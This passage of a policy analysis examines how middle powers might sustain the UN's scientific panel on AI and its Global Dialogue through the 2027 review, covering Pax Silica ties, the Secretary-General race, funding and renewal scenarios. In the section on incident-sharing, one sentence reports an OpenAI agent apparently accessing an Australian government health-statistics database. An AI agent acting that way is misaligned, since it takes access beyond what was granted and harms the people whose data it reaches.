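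This is decent evidence that membership does not require obedience, but those governments gave up very little by voting as they did, and Japan and the United Kingdom can resist pressure more easily than El Salvador can. In November Japan, Australia and Norway, all in Pax Silica by then, voted with the United States against Russia's draft resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue. New Zealand and Switzerland, which are outside the partnership, voted the same way, so objections to the draft explain these votes better than membership does.

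The brokers' conduct in Geneva also shows little sign of American control. El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors contradicted the American doctrine of local governance in their summary, and Tammsaar mentioned a "shared minimum baseline" less than two weeks after Estonia signed the pro-growth statement. Costa Rica's minister opposed uniform laws, a position the United States would like, but so did the ministers from Indonesia and Kenya, which are outside Pax Silica.

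The governments' own priorities are enough to explain why the summary's main conclusions dealt so little with safety, though this could also suggest American influence. The timing makes that influence less likely, because the Co-Chairs had been preparing the Dialogue for about eight months when Pax Silica held its June summit. Still, the ambassadors' public statements cannot rule it out, since ambassadors who drop a proposal for fear of Washington usually don't announce it.

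The brokers already depended on the United States before June. El Salvador uses the US dollar as its currency and receives a lot of money from Salvadorans who work in the United States. Estonia borders Russia and relies on NATO for its defense. A non-binding declaration and a customs project that may never reach either country probably add little to these ties.

The greater risk may be to a broker's reputation for fairness. López and Tammsaar needed China and the Group of 77 to trust them, but their governments had just joined or begun observing a partnership meant to reduce reliance on China. No one is known to have complained that this made them biased, and China sent a minister to their meeting. The risk would grow if a future UN dispute concerned chip exports or the other restrictions that Pax Silica's members want to coordinate.

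### Does it keep a channel open?

The June summit put the brokers' representatives in the same meeting as American officials who matter for the Dialogue. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) reports that Kratsios attended. An adviser from his office spoke for the United States in Geneva a week and a half later, and her speech was milder than the US delegate's remarks to the Assembly in February.

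There is little basis for crediting Pax Silica with that. There is no known evidence that Costa Rica, El Salvador or Estonia raised the Dialogue at the summit. The United States had already softened its position a little in February, when it signed the New Delhi declaration, before any of the three countries had joined Pax Silica. Since then, it has not withdrawn its objections to the Panel or appeared among the Panel's donors. If the three countries used their new channel for the UN process, it has had no visible effect.

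The EU has done slightly better on another subject. During the talks on the San Francisco Declaration, the Trump administration wanted to use the term "super intelligence". The Commission asked for a clarification, because EU law regulates "artificial intelligence" and a second term could cause legal confusion. The final text has a footnote saying that, for some participants, the two terms mean the same thing, as 凤凰网 reported. A partner can therefore change an American text, at least when Washington gives up nothing by agreeing. The EU also had things the United States wanted, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Costa Rica and El Salvador have nothing comparable to trade for American support at the UN.

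## The 2027 review: can middle powers keep the Panel and the Dialogue going?

The Panel and the Dialogue have no expiry date, but the General Assembly can decide their future in a review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027. Their supporters almost certainly have enough votes to keep both. Middle powers could also supply the diplomats, experts and money, since the sums are small for a government. They can offer much less access to the most advanced AI systems, because companies in the United States and China build most of them.

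### The timetable

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A new Secretary-General should take office |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York, where the Panel presents its next annual report |
| By September 2027 | The Co-Chairs consult governments on "common understandings" |
| September 2027 | The Assembly's 82nd session opens, with the high-level review due the same month |
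| 2028 | Third Dialogue, in Geneva if the meetings keep alternating |
| 20 January 2029 | The next US presidential term begins |
| 11 February 2029 | The terms of the Panel's 40 members end |

The Assembly's President, Khalilur Rahman, appointed the new Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), they are the UN ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people. South Korea is a US ally and a founding member of Pax Silica, so Washington has little reason to see it as hostile. Saint Kitts and Nevis is one of the small island states that most need help with AI capacity.

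Cha and Williams have less time than their predecessors and more to do. They were appointed 199 days before the opening in New York, while López and Tammsaar had 248 days to prepare for Geneva. They must also lead consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, whereas their predecessors only had to write a summary.

The resolution sets no date for these consultations. The Co-Chairs must take into account the summaries of "previous Dialogues", but only one will exist until they write their own. López and Tammsaar published the Geneva summary on 8 September 2026, 63 days after that Dialogue ended. At that pace, the New York summary would appear in early July 2027, about two months before the review. Starting the consultations in the winter would be safer, but governments would begin negotiating before seeing the Panel's first comprehensive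 report.

Sources disagree on when the review will take place. Tanner and colleagues and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both wrote that it would coincide with the New York session in May 2027. But the resolution places the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, and May 2027 falls in the 81st. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives September 2027, which is consistent with the resolution. The 82nd session runs until September 2028, so a difficult negotiation could continue into 2028.

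### Will the Dialogue meet only once more?

Participants at the private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarized said that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution does not support the claim about the Dialogue. In paragraph 5, the UN General Assembly decided "to convene the Dialogue annually" and set no end date. Paragraph 6 lists where the Dialogue will "initially" meet in 2026 and 2027, which suggests that more meetings would follow.

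Paragraph 12 allows the Assembly to consider and decide on the "continuation of the terms of reference" of the Panel and the Dialogue during the review, but does not require it to. If the Assembly does nothing, the better reading is that the Dialogue keeps meeting every year. The word "continuation" could suggest that the Dialogue ends unless the Assembly renews it, but this is a weak argument, because the Assembly often reviews bodies that have no end date, and an earlier draft required a review that the final text only permits.

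The participants were closer to the truth about planning. The New York session is the last with a fixed place, and the third session still needs new Co-Chairs, a host meeting and staff. If the third session takes place in early July 2028 and needs the same 248 days of preparation as the first, work would have to start around 1 November 2027, only weeks after the review is due. Opponents could therefore do a lot of damage without winning a vote if they delayed a decision until spring 2028.

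The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls itself a "standing" UN mechanism, which is roughly right. Its members serve three-year terms, but the resolution sets no limit on the life of the Panel itself. However, paragraph 12 also covers the Panel, so the Assembly could rewrite its terms of reference in late 2027, when the 40 members would still have more than a year to serve.

### A Secretary-General nobody has chosen

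The next Secretary-General will provide staff for both the Panel and the Dialogue and recommend the next list of Panel members. António Guterres leaves on 31 December 2026. On 4 December, the Security Council had still not agreed on any of the eight candidates (Arab News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) points out that the UN Charter has no rule for cases where the Council fails to agree.

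A candidate for secretary-general needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The front-runner is Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who leads the UN's trade and development body. Leaked results of the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, gave her 11 votes in favor and four against, but two of the four were from permanent members (People's Daily Online's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026)). Ten days earlier, Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) had reported that none of the eight was safe from a veto.

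The next Secretary-General has not been chosen, and the candidates' records only hint at their views on AI. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, led the UN human rights office in 2021 when it called for bans on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law and a moratorium on selling and using high-risk systems. GWL Voices (2026) found that AI was among the ten words Guyana's Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett used most in the candidates' public debates. This is thin evidence, because a candidate can mention AI often without having a plan for the Panel.

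If Grynspan won, a citizen of Costa Rica, one of the four brokers, would lead the UN. She could not act for Costa Rica in that job, but she would know developing countries' complaints about finance better than most. The United States has far more power over this choice than over the review, because it has a veto in the Security Council but not in the General Assembly.

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a key task for the next Secretary-General will be to build on the Panel's report and on several initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva, including the child safety pledge, the proposed Global Fund and an initiative on AI's environmental transparency. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which proposed an international AI panel to the UN in 2023, so they are not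 neutral about the Panel's success. A successor could easily drop the initiatives they list. Guterres's pledge depends mostly on his own advocacy, while the Panel and the Dialogue exist under an Assembly resolution that a new Secretary-General cannot cancel. Spain and Costa Rica secured that protection in 2025.

### What could governments agree on?

The Co-Chairs need consensus among governments, not just a majority. In their summary, López and Tammsaar noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything specific.

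Protecting children looks like the most promising subject. It was among the most prominent themes in Geneva, and the United States has accepted some of the substance in the G7. At their June 2026 summit in France, G7 leaders called for a safer digital space for minors, with AI systems suited to the user's age and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. An understanding in New York could repeat those points almost word for word and ask countries outside the G7 to join.

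This might still fail, because in August 2025 the United States objected to negotiating common understandings at all. It could therefore support a sentence at the G7 and reject the same sentence at the UN. If it did, the Co-Chairs would have to choose between a document that most governments accept and no document. The resolution sets no minimum number of governments that must agree. The Co-Chairs could probably publish an understanding with the names of the governments that share it, but they should announce this rule before the talks start, or the losing side will call it a trick.

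Countries might also agree to share information about AI incidents. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States and China have a channel for such events, but Australia's case shows that other countries need one too. A modest understanding could list what a government should tell the affected country and how quickly. Capacity-building, the developing countries' first priority, will be harder, because an understanding without money would give them little beyond what they already got in Geneva.

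### Has the United States changed its position since September?

On the day of Australia's disclosure, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That remark is slightly more useful to a broker than his speech to the Council a year earlier, because it implies that dialogue is acceptable as long as it doesn't lead to governance. It also suggests that the United States will watch for signs that the common understandings are turning into rules.

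The United States is not known to have changed its view of the Panel or the Dialogue since then. In November it discussed AI with China and voted against Russia's draft resolution on the two bodies, but we can't tell from either action how it would vote on a neutral renewal. It has never objected to everything the UN might do with AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that President Trump told the Assembly in 2025 that the UN could play a constructive role in particular projects, such as an AI system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

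The timing is not much help to the brokers. The review falls in the middle of Trump's term. The next president takes office 22 days before the Panel members' terms end, so even a friendlier administration would have little time to influence the next list.

### What the work needs, and who can supply it

The four brokers and the two new Co-Chairs' countries differ greatly in size and wealth.

| Need | What it involves | What these six countries can supply |
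|---|---|---|
| Votes | A simple majority to renew, two-thirds for budget questions | Six votes, and contacts in the EU, Latin America, the Caribbean and Asia |
| Staff | A secretariat and two ambassadors' teams each year | Spain and South Korea could lend officials; the smaller missions can spare very few |
| Money | Perhaps up to $5 million a year for Panel staff, plus meetings and translation | Spain already contributes and South Korea could; Estonia could give a little |
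| Expert time | 40 part-time members, and outside reviewers | Mainly Spain, South Korea and Estonia, within the limit of two members per nationality |
| Access to models and developers | Test results, incident reports and unreleased systems | Very little for closed American models, more for models that anyone can download |

Funding depends on whether governments are willing to pay. If ten governments shared the $5 million, each would pay $500,000 a year, about seven times what Spain gave the OECD's semiconductor network in 2026. That is a trivial sum for South Korea or Spain but a noticeable one for Saint Kitts and Nevis. If the money came from the UN's regular budget instead, it would take up about 0.15% of that budget, and the American share would be $1.1 million. Secure funding would therefore cost the United States very little, but it would have to agree to pay for a Panel it opposes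 or be outvoted.

It is easier to find experts for the Panel than to get their employers to release them. The Panel had plenty of applicants for its first 40 places, but a member whose university expects a full teaching load still has to fit in several online meetings a week during the drafting season. A government could help cheaply by paying for a replacement lecturer, or for someone to check references and translations, but it would have to do so without choosing what the member writes.

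Middle powers cannot simply buy access to computing power. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the Panel. If all other countries pooled the remaining 10%, they would have two-thirds of China's share and less than one-seventh of the American share. They could not pool all of it, since much of that capacity probably belongs to companies with other plans.

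The Panel does not need this much computing because it reviews existing research rather than training models. But researchers cannot publish results about systems they have not tested. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets developers give the US government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the UN no role. The American standards agency also has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Tanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear how these agreements relate to the order.

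A country can sometimes get access to executives by hosting a meeting. France brought leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others to a working lunch at the G7 summit. Governments can use such meetings to ask companies to cooperate, but not to check how a model behaves. South Korea, which has its own AI industry, can probably help more here than the original four brokers.

### Proposals for coalitions

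The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, dealings between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, which might eventually bring the other efforts together. A coalition does not need the General Assembly's permission, and one country's objection cannot block it. The United States also favors coalitions, at least those it can shape. Middle powers could work together on several proposals from 2026.

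Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, want a "hub-and-spoke" structure for the Dialogue. Regional meetings would take place regularly between the annual sessions and have the mandate and money to shape the Dialogue's priorities. People who know how a farming app in Kenya or a welfare algorithm in Brazil works in practice could then bring that evidence to the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's January 2026 proposal for shared regional computing would fit well with this structure. But regional meetings need staff and travel money, and a small mission may find five extra meetings a year harder to manage than one big one.

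They also propose that the Dialogue equip regulators with disclosure requirements, procurement standards and ways to report incidents. Middle powers could set procurement standards without waiting for the UN. For example, twelve governments could put the same clause into their contracts for AI systems, requiring suppliers to disclose test results and report serious failures. A company could ignore one small customer but would be more reluctant to lose twelve. This seems to me the most practical idea, because governments already have the legal power to set conditions on what they buy. But suppliers might raise prices or decline to bid, and a country that wants American chips may not want to annoy American companies.

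Shared testing has support among policy specialists. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July discussion generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the existing government AI safety institutes, and for more data on how AI performs in real use. Participants also saw structural and timing obstacles to collecting that data. Middle powers could divide the work, with one country testing models in its own languages and another testing medical uses, but most would still depend on developers for access to unreleased systems.

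China is already competing for this role. At the UN telecommunications agency's July summit in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their testing skills and benchmarks. A middle power could join without accepting Chinese results uncritically. But if most developing countries learned to test AI through a Chinese network, the Dialogue would have to work with the standards they had learned there.

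The AI for Good Global Commission takes a different approach by putting political leaders and companies in the same group. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched it in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from Estonia, Singapore, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. This gives the commission better access than the Panel's secretariat is likely to get by writing to companies. However, the commission's first priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline, and it has no mandate to examine AI models.

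Aneja and Gupta criticized the Dialogue on the grounds that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not make them equally powerful. This criticism applies at least as well to such a commission. Coalitions also have a legitimacy problem, because many developing countries dislike clubs of rich states, and China will remind them of this. A coalition that tests models or sets contract terms could reduce this suspicion by publishing its results, letting any country adopt them and reporting to the Dialogue each year. The UN would then spread the results without producing them.

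### Renewal by consensus

The easiest way to renew the two bodies by consensus would be to change almost nothing. The Assembly would confirm the annual report and the annual meeting, keep both bodies out of military matters, and avoid any phrase that sounds like a step towards regulation. The United States could then dissociate itself from the parts it disliked, as it did in August and December 2025, and let the text pass.

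The review covers the whole Compact, including data and internet access, and this breadth could help or hurt the Panel and the Dialogue. In December 2025, the United States tolerated a reference to the Panel in a broad text on the information society because the text contained enough that it wanted. But a broad text also gives states more to object to, and any state can ask for a separate vote on the paragraph about the Panel. The brokers would need to find out early what the United States wants from the rest of the review, and South Korea is well placed to ask.

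A consensus resolution would let supporters keep claiming that every government accepts the Panel and the Dialogue, which would be useful in later negotiations. But it would probably again lack secure funding, and developing countries would lose the most. The Group of 77 and China gave up its main requests in 2025, and it may refuse to do so again unless richer members offer something outside the resolution, such as a multi-year contribution to training. Spain, Germany and Japan could make that offer without American approval.

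### Renewal by vote

Renewal by vote looks somewhat more likely than renewal by consensus, because the United States has already forced one vote over the Panel and can force another without a partner. Supporters should win such a vote easily, since the 117 to 2 vote on the Panel's members in February shows that few governments will oppose a neutral text, even when the United States encourages them to.

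The November vote on Russia's draft, 79 to 57, shows that a text can win enough support for an ordinary resolution but not for a budget question, which needs a two-thirds majority. The draft won 58% of the 136 yes and no votes, and two-thirds would have been 91 votes. If one bloc controlled the renewal text and used it to push its own ideas about AI, the Panel and the Dialogue might be renewed but lose the vote on their funding. The middle powers should therefore agree on a draft before Russia or anyone else presents a rival one, and show it to the Group of 77 before the press.

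A vote would also let the majority drop the compromises it had offered the United States and add a small regular budget, published conflict-of-interest declarations or a clearer outcome for the Dialogue. Each addition might lose some votes. A budget could worry governments that want to cut UN spending, and Europeans would probably resist any new right for governments to supervise the scientists.

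The political effects of outvoting the United States again are harder to estimate. American officials would have another reason to ignore the Panel's findings. American companies, especially those that want federal contracts, might also hesitate to help a body that their government had voted against twice. In a June memorandum on national security, Trump ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. There is no sign that anyone has threatened a company over the Panel, and several Panel members still work for American firms. But access to American companies would be the hardest thing for the middle powers to replace, so they have a good reason to keep a renewal text polite even when they are sure of winning the vote.

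### Lapse or merger

The Assembly could end the two bodies by majority vote, but a majority for this seems unlikely. The bodies are more likely to lapse through neglect. Governments might fail to finish the review, the next President of the Assembly might appoint Co-Chairs late, and donors might withhold support until they know whether the bodies will continue. The Dialogue would then still have a mandate to meet every year, but nobody would have prepared the meeting.

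The Panel could survive for a while without the Dialogue. Its members would keep their seats until February 2029, and its Co-Chairs could still address the Assembly up to twice a year. But the resolution requires the Panel to present its annual report at the Dialogue, so the report would lose its main audience, and it would be harder to persuade busy experts to write the next one.

Merging the Dialogue with another event would be a more orderly way to save money. It already meets alongside two larger events, the AI for Good summit in Geneva and the science and technology forum in New York. Governments could make it one day of either event, or combine it with the forums on the information society. Small delegations would have one less trip to make, the UN would need fewer staff, and the change might answer the American complaint about bureaucracy. A merger would need the hosts' agreement and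 a decision on who sets the agenda.

The drawbacks of a merger would depend on the host. The telecommunications agency is good at attracting companies and engineers, but governments distrusted the UN's agencies in 2025 and gave them only a limited role. At a large trade event, a minister from a poor country might again struggle to get three minutes to speak. The Panel should keep its own members and editorial control in any merger, because an agency that also runs AI projects would have an obvious conflict of interest in writing a scientific report.

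Costa Rica, El Salvador and Saint Kitts and Nevis lack the money and staff to run the meeting, so none of them can prevent a slow lapse alone. Before the review, they could ask for a named host for 2028 and written commitments from several richer governments to provide funding for at least two years. Neither needs American consent, and governments could announce both in New York in May.
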